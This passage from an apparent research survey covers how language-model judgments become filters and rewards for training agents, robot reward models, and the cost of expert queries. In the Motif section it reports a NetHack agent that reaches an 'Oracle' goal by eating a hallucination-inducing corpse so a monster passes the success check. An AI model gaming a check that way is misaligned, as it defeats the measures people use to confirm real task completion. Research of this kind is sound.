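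JEV completes only 42.9% of ALFWorld tasks by itself. It does worst when one step has to come before another, as in heating a mug before putting it on a table. It completes 14.7% of these tasks, compared with 70.8% of tasks that involve two objects and no fixed order. It typically puts the mug down without heating it, because that is the quickest way to satisfy part of the instruction. The lettuce task from the beginning has the same problem, since putting the slice in the fridge is easier than washing it first.

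Liu and colleagues tested whether JEV lacks the necessary knowledge, using 116 states in which the agent stands at the destination with an object that still needs cleaning, heating or cooling. With the full instruction, JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to placing the object and 14.6% to the necessary earlier step. When they removed the placement from the instruction, the earlier step got 77.6%. JEV can evidently identify this step, but it favors the easier goal when the instruction includes both. A general reminder to consider dependencies between requirements hardly helped, and five other models had the same weakness.

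As a judge, JEV can use the rest of the attempt, which shows what each action led to. In one attempt, the learner puts an unheated mug in a cabinet, takes it out again, heats it and puts it back. Given only the history up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole attempt, it scored the placement at 0.60, which is still high for a mistake, but below the 0.76 it gave to opening the microwave.

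The wording of the question matters as much as the hindsight. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning, supplementing the usual success reward with JEV's scores. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that this model completed.

| What JEV sees and answers | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No scores, success reward only | 72.8 |
| History only: will the task succeed? | 79.0 |
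| History only: did this action help? | 78.3 |
| Whole attempt: will the task succeed? | 69.3 |
| Whole attempt: did this action help? | 82.9 |

A model that can see the whole attempt gives nearly the same answer for every action in it when asked about success. Actions that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. When Liu and colleagues asked instead whether the action had helped, the difference grew to 0.36. In WebShop, the best combination raised the learner from 56.8% to 71.4%.

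The improvement was greatest on tasks with a fixed order, where JEV was weakest. The learner's success rate on these tasks reached 86.8%, about six times JEV's. That would be hard to achieve by copying JEV's choices, which usually lead to failure on these tasks.

Hindsight probably helped GPT-4 in the same way in Zhong and colleagues' study. GPT-4 had the outcome of each action when it served as a judge, but only the history when it served as an expert choosing one action at a time. This suggests that a judge should assess an attempt after it ends where possible. Filtered imitation allows this because training starts only afterwards.

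Liu and colleagues did not train a learner to copy JEV's actions, so they did not measure how much better judging is than copying. They took the 72.8% baseline from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves. Their learner also received true success rewards, which a learner in filtered imitation may not have.

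## How are a model's judgments turned into rewards for reinforcement learning?

### What a reward adds to a filter

Unlike a filter, reinforcement learning also trains on rejected behaviour, by giving negative weights to actions that turn out worse than average. These negative weights matter only because rollouts are limited. With unlimited fresh rollouts, they would make no difference, because subtracting an average from all the weights in a state leaves the expected update unchanged. Suppose the learner has only one rollout from a state where it usually does well, and the judge rejects its action. A filter then has nothing to train on, but a reward below the usual level immediately makes that action less likely. This helps more when there are few alternatives. Touchdown has two options, so moving away from one means moving towards the other, whereas moving away from one action in ScienceWorld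 leaves some 1,900 candidates.

Rewards can also differ in size. Washing the lettuce can earn five times as much reward as picking it up, whereas a filter that accepts both actions gives them equal weight as examples to copy.

Finally, earlier steps can get credit for later rewards. In reinforcement learning, an action is evaluated by its *return*, the sum of all rewards from that step on, with each reward shrunk by a factor γ for every step it lies in the future. Suppose the learner is holding the dirty slice and takes four steps, and the judge rewards only the two that visibly achieve something. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

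| Step | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the sink | 0 | 1.63 |
| Wash the slice | 1 | 1.81 |
| Go to the fridge | 0 | 0.90 |
| Put the slice inside | 1 | 1.00 |

Going to the sink gets no reward of its own, but its return is 0.9 times the return of washing the slice. If the same verdicts were used as a filter, the learner would copy only the two rewarded steps, so it would learn what to do at the sink but not to go there.

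However, a return depends on everything that happens later in the attempt, so it is noisy, and it describes only the policy that produced it. The learner therefore needs more attempts than with a filter and has to keep making new ones. The game-playing agents described below practise for up to 2 billion steps, though they start without any pretraining. The size of the rewards must also be tuned, because a badly scaled reward can outweigh another or make the learner repeat one rewarded event forever.

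Experiments rarely isolate the choice between reward and filter, and the *DeepSeekMath* comparison is no exception.

### Motif

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) turns a language model's comparisons into rewards for NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different in every game. The game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of screens. The language model reads only these messages, while the learner also sees the map and its health.

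1. An existing agent practises for a billion steps to maximise the game score. Klissarov and colleagues record 100 games after every 100 million steps, in each of ten training runs.
2. Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter version, compares the messages from 500,000 random pairs of screens. The prompt asks what the model knows about NetHack, then for an analysis of both messages, and then for a choice of the first, the second or neither.
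3. A small network, the *reward model*, learns to give each message a number that fits these preferences.
4. A new learner trains by reinforcement learning on these numbers, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

In one comparison, the first message mentions a staircase up and an orcish helmet, and the second is "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chooses the first because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The staircase leads up, so the reason is wrong, but the choice is still sensible.

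The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of deriving scores from comparisons. If r(o) is the reward for an observation o, the probability that the language model prefers o₁ to o₂ is

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))).

Training minimises

L = −E[log P(preferred ≻ other)].

If the language model chose neither message, the loss uses the average of log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) and log P(o₂ ≻ o₁), which pulls the two rewards together. A gap of 2 between two rewards corresponds to a preference probability of 88%, however high or low the rewards are.

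Only the differences between the fitted rewards matter, so the rewards have no natural zero. Klissarov and colleagues therefore shift and rescale them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They set rewards below the median to zero to reduce noise from mistaken preferences. They also divide each reward by the cube of the number of times its message has appeared in the current game, so the second "The door opens." gets an eighth of the reward of the first.

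The division was essential. Without it, the learner looped endlessly, pursuing armour and weapons that the language model rated highly but that the learner could not use with its available actions.

### What the learner gained

An agent that trained only on the language model's rewards reached a higher game score than one that trained on the score itself, and an agent that trained on both did better still. Two harder tasks give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents that trained on this reward alone never succeeded, and adding a bonus for seeing new things did not help. Motif made progress on both tasks even without the game's reward. In an easier task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than agents with the novelty bonus but eventually performed worse.

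The gains probably come partly from the language model rewarding events that lead to something good later. Opening a door has no value in itself, but it usually leads to new rooms. The agent therefore gets its reward early and depends less on later returns to learn which actions helped.

The rewards also changed how the agent played. The score-trained agent rushed down to levels where the monsters were too strong for it, while the agent with the language model's rewards fought more, gained experience and lived longer. The score-trained agent also killed its pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points. The agent with the language model's rewards did so in 33.4% of games, although this varied a lot between training runs.

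One sentence in the prompt can change the agent's priorities. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, a request to favour gold led to 106% more gold, a request to favour combat led to 150% more kills, and a request to favour descents led to only 17% more descents.

### A goal reached by hallucination

In another task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this without human demonstrations. With Motif's rewards added to the task's reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

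However, the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed and ate the mold, then stayed near another monster without attacking. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so that monster might eventually look like the Oracle, and the task's success check accepted this.

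The agent that trained on the task's reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect *misalignment by composition*, in which combining two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produces unintended behaviour. The loophole was in the success check, but the agent became capable enough to reach it only when it also trained on the language model's rewards. A check that has worked for a weak agent may therefore fail once a second reward makes the agent stronger.

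When the check counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still found the Oracle, but less often. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning also stopped the agent from using the loophole, and the agent learned to go down the dungeon, a difference nobody could have predicted from reading the two prompts.

### Judging while the learner trains

Motif takes its messages from an agent that had already trained for a billion steps on the game score, but a language model is less necessary for a task with such an informative reward. Motif also requires all the labelling to finish before the new learner starts.

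ONI, the system in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), gathers the judgments during training instead. The learner plays 480 copies of NetHack at once, at about 30,000 steps a second in total. On a separate machine, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labels messages, starting with the newest, and play continues without pausing for the labels. Over 2 billion steps, which take 19 to 20 hours, the model labels about 810,000 messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

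Zheng and colleagues compare three ways of turning the answers into rewards.

| Method | Question for the language model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | The stored answer, 1 or 0, and 0 if there is none yet |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a small model trained on the answers predicts "helpful", otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A score fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, as in Motif |

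The classifier does the same job as the language feedback model of Zhong and colleagues, but its outputs serve as rewards rather than as a filter.

Classification matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, and did worse only on the Oracle task, where the hallucination trick still counted as success. When the agents trained without reward from the game, classification did better than Motif on three of four measures of progress. It did so without the billion steps of earlier play that Motif used.

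Retrieval was slightly but consistently worse than classification. It came close because the same helpful messages keep coming up early in the game. With only 1% of the labels, retrieval's performance collapsed, while classification did about as well as before. Producing more labels by running the language model on four graphics processors instead of one made no clear difference.

Ranking did not perform significantly better than classification, although it can express that a rare artefact is worth more than a few coins. Zheng and colleagues suspect this ability would matter more later in the game, where events are more varied. Ranking also depended on how they chose the pairs. When they removed duplicate messages first, the learner failed, probably because the blank message, by far the most common, then appeared in too few comparisons to get a reliable reward.

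One of their baselines replaces the language model with standard word vectors. It adds up the vectors for the message and for a description of the goal, and rewards the learner when the two sums are similar. With the same division by repeat counts, this did nearly as well as Motif and ONI. It failed only when the goal was more complicated, producing almost the same behaviour for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" as for the reverse, whereas ONI produced two clearly different agents. In these early-game tasks, a language model may therefore be most valuable for following specific instructions. Dividing by counts is not enough on its own, though, because Klissarov and colleagues found that giving every message the same reward was not competitive with Motif.

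### Judging images

Robots don't produce text messages describing what they have done, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies Motif's idea to pairs of camera images. A vision-language model such as Gemini first describes how well each image meets the goal, then uses that description to choose one image or neither. A reward model learns from these choices while the robot trains. Each time the reward model changes, the system uses it to recalculate all the rewards stored with earlier experience.

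On seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it, this worked better than earlier methods and better than asking the same kind of model for a score from 0 to 1. Such scores tend to be noisy and inconsistent. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the method with the original code and got similar results for opening a drawer and sweeping a cube into a hole, but lower ones for pushing a ball into a goal.

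The comparisons need not be very accurate. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), the most consistent of several vision-language models picked the better image more than 70% of the time in every task. If a judge compares two images and is right 70% of the time, with random errors, the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between their rewards. With 95% accuracy, the gap would be 2.94. The better image gets the higher reward in both cases, but other noise can hide the smaller gap more easily. If the judge is wrong about a pair most of the time, the worse image gets the higher reward.

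### Robot reward models in 2026

General vision-language models have so far been unreliable as robot judges, so several groups have trained specialised ones. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters to watch a whole attempt and score it from 1 to 5. They have to create examples of failure because most robot recordings show successes. To do this, they pair a video with an instruction it doesn't satisfy, or cut the video short. They then use the scores as rewards to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

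| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot. For each video frame, the model predicts how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. During training, it also learns to pick which of two videos shows the task done better.

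Comparing pairs makes it possible to train on failed attempts. Liang and colleagues treat progress in a successful demonstration as rising evenly from start to finish, but a failed attempt has no such obvious score. It is still clearly worse than a success, as is a demonstration that runs backwards partway through. Liang and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in recordings from new settings. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

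Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate on a real robot from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% for the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

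Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to select 100 relevant segments from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. A policy trained on these segments succeeded, on average, 4.5 times as often as one trained on segments chosen by the best alternative method. The same judge can both supply rewards and select training data, but the two uses were tested on different robots and tasks, so the results don't show which is better.

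*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name that got the highest scores in a recent comparison of such models. It is unclear from an instruction like "close the drawer" whether touching the handle counts as 20% or 60% of the task, so Yuheng also receives frames from one demonstration, each with a progress value. It estimates which of these frames the current image matches and takes a weighted average of their values. For example, if it gives a weight of 0.3 to a frame at 25% and 0.7 to a frame at 70%, the image scores 56.5%. The training labels are based on a written rubric instead of elapsed time, so the score can stay flat or fall.

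On 90 unfamiliar tasks, in which most attempts fail, the 27-billion-parameter version of Yuheng averaged 75.7% on three measures of agreement with the labels, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63.5% for Robometer. However, Yuheng and GPT-6 Astra received the reference frames, while Robometer is built to use only the instruction. The benchmark measures how well a model scores videos and doesn't test how well a robot learns from the scores.

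If the robot's reward at every step is its current progress score, it earns 9 by waiting at 90% for ten steps, which is more than it gets for finishing at once. If the reward is instead the change in the score, the rewards add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so the robot gains nothing by waiting or by undoing and repeating a step.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also supply rewards without judging any behaviour. In Eureka, a system from 2023, the model writes a program that calculates the reward from the simulator's state, for example from the distance between a gripper and a handle. According to Zheng and colleagues, the model then revises the code using summary statistics from agents that trained on it. Each training run can take any number of steps without calling the model. But the code needs exact state information, which a real robot often lacks,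 and such code is hard to write for images or free text.

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) combines reward programs with a model's judgments. GPT-5.5 splits each task into steps and writes a reward program for each one. During training, a smaller vision-language model judges from images whether the current step is complete. If so, the robot gets a bonus and the next step's program takes over. The table shows average success over 75 simulated tasks for policies trained from scratch.

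| Reward | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Progress scores, best of five models | 11.8 |
| A reward only for each completed step | 11.8 |
| Code for each step, vision-language model confirms completion | 49.0 |
| Code for each step, program confirms completion | 58.8 |

Much of the advantage over progress scores probably comes from the code's access to the simulator's exact state. Robometer, one of the five progress models, reached only 4.4%. On the real robot, it had started with a policy that already succeeded in a fifth of attempts, which is much easier than learning from scratch.

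The program was the better judge overall, but the vision-language model did better where completion is hard to define in code. With the model as judge, the robot completed 31.5% of tasks with cloth and other deformable objects, compared with 27.0% with the program, and 51.9% of tasks with fluids, compared with 39.5%.

### Steps, attempts or pairs

Verdicts on single steps suit long tasks that the learner rarely finishes, because it can earn rewards for partial progress. But it may collect the same reward repeatedly, as Motif's agents did when their rewards weren't divided by counts. Wrong approvals can also hinder learning. In an experiment with artificial errors, Zhang and colleagues found that wrongly accepting unfinished steps 30% of the time reduced the success rate from 94.0% to 21.8%, while wrongly rejecting finished steps at the same rate reduced it to 66.0%. The robot can try again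 after a wrong rejection, but after a wrong approval it starts training on the next step too early.

A verdict on the whole attempt leaves less room for such loops and takes only one call to the judge. It works when the learner already succeeds sometimes, as in the experiments on real robots. A graded verdict seems safer than a yes or no. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to give scores from 1 to 5 was nearly as good a source of rewards as the simulator, while a model trained to say only whether the attempt succeeded was much worse. The simulator's own rewards were also yes or no, so the second model did worse because it had not learned to judge success well enough.

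Asking the judge to compare two items is most useful when it can't reliably score items one at a time, as with failed robot attempts or images. A reward model must then turn the answers into numbers, which need rescaling before the learner can use them. When a message is plainly helpful or unhelpful, as is the case early in NetHack, a yes-or-no judgment is simpler and worked just as well.

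## How much improvement does a given spend on expert queries buy?

Researchers often call a training method sample-efficient, but they don't all count the same thing. At least four quantities can be in short supply.

| Quantity | What it includes | Where it tends to be the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Every action that the learner or the expert carries out | Real robots and slow simulators |
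| Model calls | Every request to the expert or judge | Human experts and slow models |
| Tokens paid for | All the text the model reads and writes, even for attempts that a filter later discards | Commercial models |
| Tokens kept | The expert's text in the final training data | Training time |

A method can use few expert tokens but many tokens overall. *SynAct* (2026) describes an agent that learns from occasional expert feedback. One iteration calls the expert once and uses about 10,000 expert tokens, while two rival methods call it 50 to 100 times and use 150,000 and 200,000. But to choose what to ask about, the agent first attempts every training task eight times, so it uses eight times as many of its own tokens as the rivals do. Expert tokens make up only about 15% of the rivals' total, so SynAct uses roughly seven times as many tokens overall. This is worthwhile if the expert is a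 person, but probably not if the expert is a cheap model and the environment is slow.

### What one expert turn costs

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* estimates the cost of an expert as

C = p_in (N_in − N_cache) + p_cache N_cache + p_out N_out.

N_in and N_out are the numbers of input and output tokens over all calls, N_cache is the number of input tokens that the provider has recently processed, and each p is a price per token. Caching matters for agents because every request begins with the same history as the last one.

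Suppose the expert takes over from a learner with a history of 20,000 tokens, and each expert turn and each observation that follows it are 500 tokens long. Per token, input costs 1 unit, cached input 0.1 and output 5. The expert's first turn costs 20,000 units for the history and 2,500 for the output, or 22,500 in total. If the expert continues, the history is cached and costs 2,000. The expert's last turn and the new observation add 1,000 and the output adds 2,500, so the second turn costs 5,500. The third costs 5,600.

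| Consecutive expert turns | Total cost | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| 3 | 33,600 | 11,200 |
| 10 | 75,600 | 7,560 |
| 30 | 222,600 | 7,420 |

One turn from each of three attempts would cost 67,500 in total, twice as much as three consecutive turns from one attempt, but would cover more varied situations. The cost per turn hardly falls further after about ten consecutive turns.

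A full demonstration costs less per turn than a single correction late in an attempt because the demonstration starts from a short prompt. With a 1,000-token prompt, a 20-turn demonstration costs 89,000 units, or 4,450 per turn, which is about a fifth of the cost of the late correction.

The example has the same price ratios as GPT-6 Astra. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives OpenAI's prices for that model as $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At those prices, one expert turn in the example would cost 22.5 cents, and three in a row would cost 33.6 cents. In the paper's experiments with a StarCraft combat simulation, the average scenario used 12.7 million input tokens, 99% of them cached, and only about 62,000 output tokens. It cost $17.13, with output making up 18%. Without the cache discount, the same usage would have cost about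 $130.

The formula still leaves out the charge for putting text into the cache. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines bills for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which list this charge separately.

### Short expert continuations

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (July 2026) uses this accounting to compare two ways of spending more on an expert. One is to collect more full demonstrations. The other is to have the expert continue the learner's own attempts, much like Lauffer and colleagues' expert corrections, but often for only a few steps.

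The researchers first train an initial learner to imitate demonstrations and let it attempt the training tasks. The expert takes over at a random step in each attempt and continues for one step, a few steps or the rest of the task. The researchers then retrain the original model on both the demonstrations and the expert's continuations.

| | HotpotQA | Terminal tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
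| Task | Answer questions by searching Wikipedia | Complete tasks on a command line | Do household tasks in text |
| Step limit in training | 5 | 32 | 50 |
| Learner | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B |
| Expert | Qwen3, 235B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3, 8B, after reinforcement learning |
| Initial demonstrations | 1,000 | 1,520 | 1,024 |
| Most demonstrations tried | 4,000 | 15,209 | 2,048 |
| Attempts for the expert to continue | 3,000 | 760 | 2,048 |

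For each environment, the next table shows the shortest continuation that clearly improved on the initial learner and at least matched the best cloned learner. Gains are in percentage points, and costs include the initial demonstrations.

| | HotpotQA | Terminal tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of continuation | 2 steps | 3 steps | To the end |
| Gain over the initial learner | 1.55 | 7.65 | 3.96 |
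| Gain over the best cloned learner | 0.50 | 5.43 | 1.12 |
| 95% interval for that gain | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.43 to 10.41 | −1.49 to 3.82 |
| Saving in expert cost against the best cloned learner | 20% | 83% | 5% |

The HotpotQA gain is reliable but tiny. In ALFWorld, the continuations may have been no better than extra demonstrations, and they cost nearly as much.

The effect is largest on the terminal tasks, though the interval is wide because the test has only 70 tasks. The initial learner solved 11.4% of them. Cloning reached its best score, 13.6%, with about 11,400 demonstrations, and solved 13.2% with all 15,209. The learner that trained on three-step continuations solved 19.1%. The saving of 83% is large mainly because cloning improved so little, gaining about two points from more than seven times as many demonstrations.

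A single expert step did not raise the score on the terminal tasks, which stayed at 11.3%. One training example suggests why. The learner has to save a list of file names without the leading "./", but its command leaves it in. The expert notices this in the output and corrects the command, then checks the file, then confirms that the task is complete. A one-step continuation would end before the check. A demonstration would not contain the mistake, because the expert gets the command right the first time.

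The expert often didn't need to continue to the end of the task. On HotpotQA, two steps did as well as full continuations at 14% lower cost. On the terminal tasks, three steps saved 22% and scored 0.6 points lower, well within the margin of error. In ALFWorld, five steps saved 22% of the expert's output tokens and scored 1.8 points lower, which could be chance. Three steps scored 3.8 points lower, which probably wasn't chance. The best length therefore depends on the task, and the researchers have no rule for choosing it in advance.

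### Which attempts are worth continuing

Filtering can save money only if it happens before the expert is queried. Keeping only the continuations in which the expert succeeded shrank the training data by 33% on HotpotQA and 11% on ALFWorld, but the expert cost the same because it had already written the discarded continuations. Accuracy did not clearly change.

Having the expert continue only the attempts in which the learner had failed cut spending on expert queries by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% in ALFWorld. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on HotpotQA and by 1.4 in ALFWorld, where the drop could be due to chance. Most of this loss disappeared when the researchers also removed everything after the expert's third step on HotpotQA and its fifth in ALFWorld from the training text. Those steps made up about 2% of the text. The researchers suspect that they come from attempts in which the expert itself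 struggled, which would make them poor examples to copy.

This method requires knowing which attempts failed. The researchers could not try it on the terminal tasks because the training tasks had no automatic checks. A judge could identify the failures instead, but its cost would then count toward the total spend.

The choice of takeover point also determines which tasks the money is spent on. Lauffer and colleagues pick it from a fixed range of turns, so every step has the same chance of being chosen. If half the attempts last 2 steps and half last 100, the long ones receive 98% of the expert's help. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* picks the takeover point from the steps of each finished attempt, so short and long attempts would each receive half.

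### The same budget without expert actions

The researchers also tested reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, starting from the same initial learner. Training on single expert steps brought the learner to 50.4% on 3,000 held-out questions, using compute equivalent to 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. Two versions of GRPO, rewarded only for correct answers, needed 1.67 and 2.09 hours to pass that score, or 4.5 and 5.6 times as much. The gap in environment use was wider, with the faster GRPO run making an estimated 57,000 attempts, based on its pace, compared with 3,000 for training on expert steps.

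The expert was a minor expense in this comparison. Its 3,000 single-step answers cost $0.67, which the researchers convert to 2 of the 22 minutes of machine time. Supervised training took 15 minutes. A 20% saving on queries would therefore be worth about 13 cents. With GPT-6 Astra as the expert and long histories, the same saving could be worth hundreds of dollars.

However, the ratio of 4 to 6 applies to a weak starting point. The initial learner came from an early version of the training procedure and scored about 46%. With the later procedure, a learner cloned from one demonstration per question scored 52.1% on the same questions, already above the target. Part of the improvement came from choosing the saved version of the model that answered the most held-out questions correctly. Choosing the one with the lowest validation loss, a common practice, would have lowered the cloned learners'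 scores by 2.1 to 6.7 points. The two-step continuations added only 1.55 points in the main experiment, so testing saved models carefully may be a better first use of the budget than buying more queries.

On-policy distillation did worse than three-step continuations in a separate ALFWorld experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter learner. The initial learner solved 69.8% of tasks in familiar rooms and 71.5% in new ones. Three-step continuations raised these rates to 82.7% and 77.2% using 0.67 H100-hours. Distillation ran for 9.9 hours, and its best scores were 73.0% in familiar rooms and 72.9% in new ones.

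Distillation used only 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations, a smaller difference than the one in cost. It needs new attempts from the current learner before every update, so its processors are idle much of the time. Keeping them busy would close much of the gap in cost, but not the gap in scores. The gap in scores may partly reflect the settings, since distillation used a learning rate 50 times lower. The researchers also trained each method only once.

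### Why online queries might not help

The proof by Foster and colleagues that online queries need not help starts from a simple observation. Let ρ be the probability that the learner departs from a deterministic expert at least once during an attempt. Until the first departure, the two policies visit the same states, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. Expert demonstrations therefore measure the right quantity, and the expected loss is at most ρ times R, the largest total reward that an attempt can earn. With n demonstrations, the learner falls short of the expert by at most about

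R log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner could represent. The length of the task does not appear, except through R if every step carries a reward. If the expert instead labels every state in n of the learner's own attempts, the guarantee for DAgger is about

uT log|Π| / n,

where T is again the number of steps and u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. When the only reward is 1 for success, DAgger has the better guarantee only if u is below 1/T. In a 50-step task, a mistake would have to reduce the expert's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with just two states and two actions in which no method can improve on cloning's rate, even though every mistake is easy to repair.

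### The replies

One reply concerns the unit of cost. Foster and colleagues count whole attempts, but an engineer can also pay for single labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger that asks about one random state per attempt and updates the learner immediately. After N labels, its shortfall is at most about uT log|Π| / N. If a label costs C times as much as one step of a demonstration, the same money buys CN/T demonstrations, for which cloning's guarantee is RT log|Π| / (CN). Queries have the better guarantee when

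C < R/u.

In the price example, C was about 5 for a single late correction. With a reward of 1 for success, queries are then worth their price if a mistake lowers the expert's chance of success by less than 20 percentage points, which is a much easier condition to meet than 2 points. This condition comes from comparing two worst-case guarantees, and actual results may differ from both.

Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated robot-control tasks with 1,000 steps each. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, though the advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. But every label needs a new attempt by the learner, so the method saves expert labels by using far more environment steps.

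The other replies are about whether the assumptions about the expert hold. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tests the case where the learner can represent the expert exactly. The expert was a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the learner was a fresh copy of the same model from before that training. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, cloning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than cloning. When the demonstrations came from a source the learner could not represent, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, cloning performed much worse than the expert.

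Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a single-step task, where errors cannot compound. Suppose an expert solves 99% of problems by a method that is too hard for the learner and 1% by a simple one that the learner could master. Only about one in 100 demonstrations is then useful. If the learner makes its own attempts, it may often try the simple method, and the expert can confirm each time that this is more plausible than the learner's other attempts. The proof that online learning succeeds also assumes that the learner cannot exploit any difference between the expert's preferences and the true reward.

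Online queries also help when the expert makes random mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that acts correctly at each step with probability 1 − η and otherwise follows some noisy policy. The learner tries to match how the expert would act without the noise. If η is 5%, about one in 13 demonstrations of a 50-step task is free of errors, but only about one in 169 of a 100-step task. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can grow exponentially with the task's length. With online queries, the number of attempts grows at most with the square of the length, because a wrong answer spoils one label and does not change which state comes next. Their main results unrealistically assume that the learner knows how the noise works, but they extend the results to unknown noise if the underlying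 expert is deterministic.

In their experiments, cloning and online methods did about equally well with a clean expert. Their online method did much better than cloning when the expert made random errors in 20% of steps while adding 31 numbers, or when it answered mathematics questions with very random sampling.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues ask whether the learner can match the expert as it is, while Sriraman and colleagues ask whether it can match the expert without its mistakes. For most language-model agents, at least one of the replies applies. In the study of short continuations, all the learners were smaller than their experts, and the ALFWorld expert failed about 7% of its training tasks. The theory therefore allows for the gains on HotpotQA and the terminal tasks but does not predict their size.

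### When a small judge repays its cost

The same cost accounting applies to judges, except that a learner may need a verdict on everything it does, which can mean millions of verdicts in a reinforcement learning run. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-operating agents, reports that judging its test set once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5.

If a small judge takes F GPU-hours to train and saves s GPU-hours in each run, it makes up for its training time after F/s runs. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, the small judge took 24 GPU-hours to train. A run with it took 48 GPU-hours, compared with 240 for a run with a 32-billion-parameter judge. It therefore saved 192 GPU-hours per run and made up for its training time an eighth of the way through the first run. The model trained with the small judge was half a point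 less accurate on familiar data and about a point less accurate on unfamiliar data than the one trained with the larger judge.

When a large model charges per verdict, training a small model to replace it as judge starts to save money roughly when the learner needs more verdicts than the large model supplied for training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o supplied 3,766 verdicts for about $2.43, so a million would cost about $645. The resulting judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, used 2.3 hours of computing during reinforcement learning, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts used 25. Total training time fell by less than these hours suggest, because much of the judging ran in parallel with other work. The learner trained with the small judge also scored higher, 0.643 against 0.594.

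By a similar estimate, the small feedback model of Zhong and colleagues breaks even after one or two rounds of practice. At a dozen tokens per 20 actions, GPT-4's output budget covered at most about 160,000 actions, and one pass through the training tasks in ScienceWorld produces around 200,000. This assumes that GPT-4 judges 20 actions per call. If it judged each action separately, the small model would break even much sooner, so part of the saving comes from batching, which does not require a small model.

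Investing in a small judge is less attractive when the tasks or standards change often, because the judge then needs new labels. The judge also has to be accurate enough. On the hard cases in *OSReward*, the two expensive judges were right 70% and 67% of the time, while the best judge that cost under $3 was right only 57% of the time. But a cheaper judge is not always worse. In ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues compared a model specialised in making decisions with a general model prompted to do the same job. The specialised model cost 43% less per score and missed 37% of the actions that completed a subgoal, while the general model missed 50%.

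## How accurate are language models as judges of behaviour?

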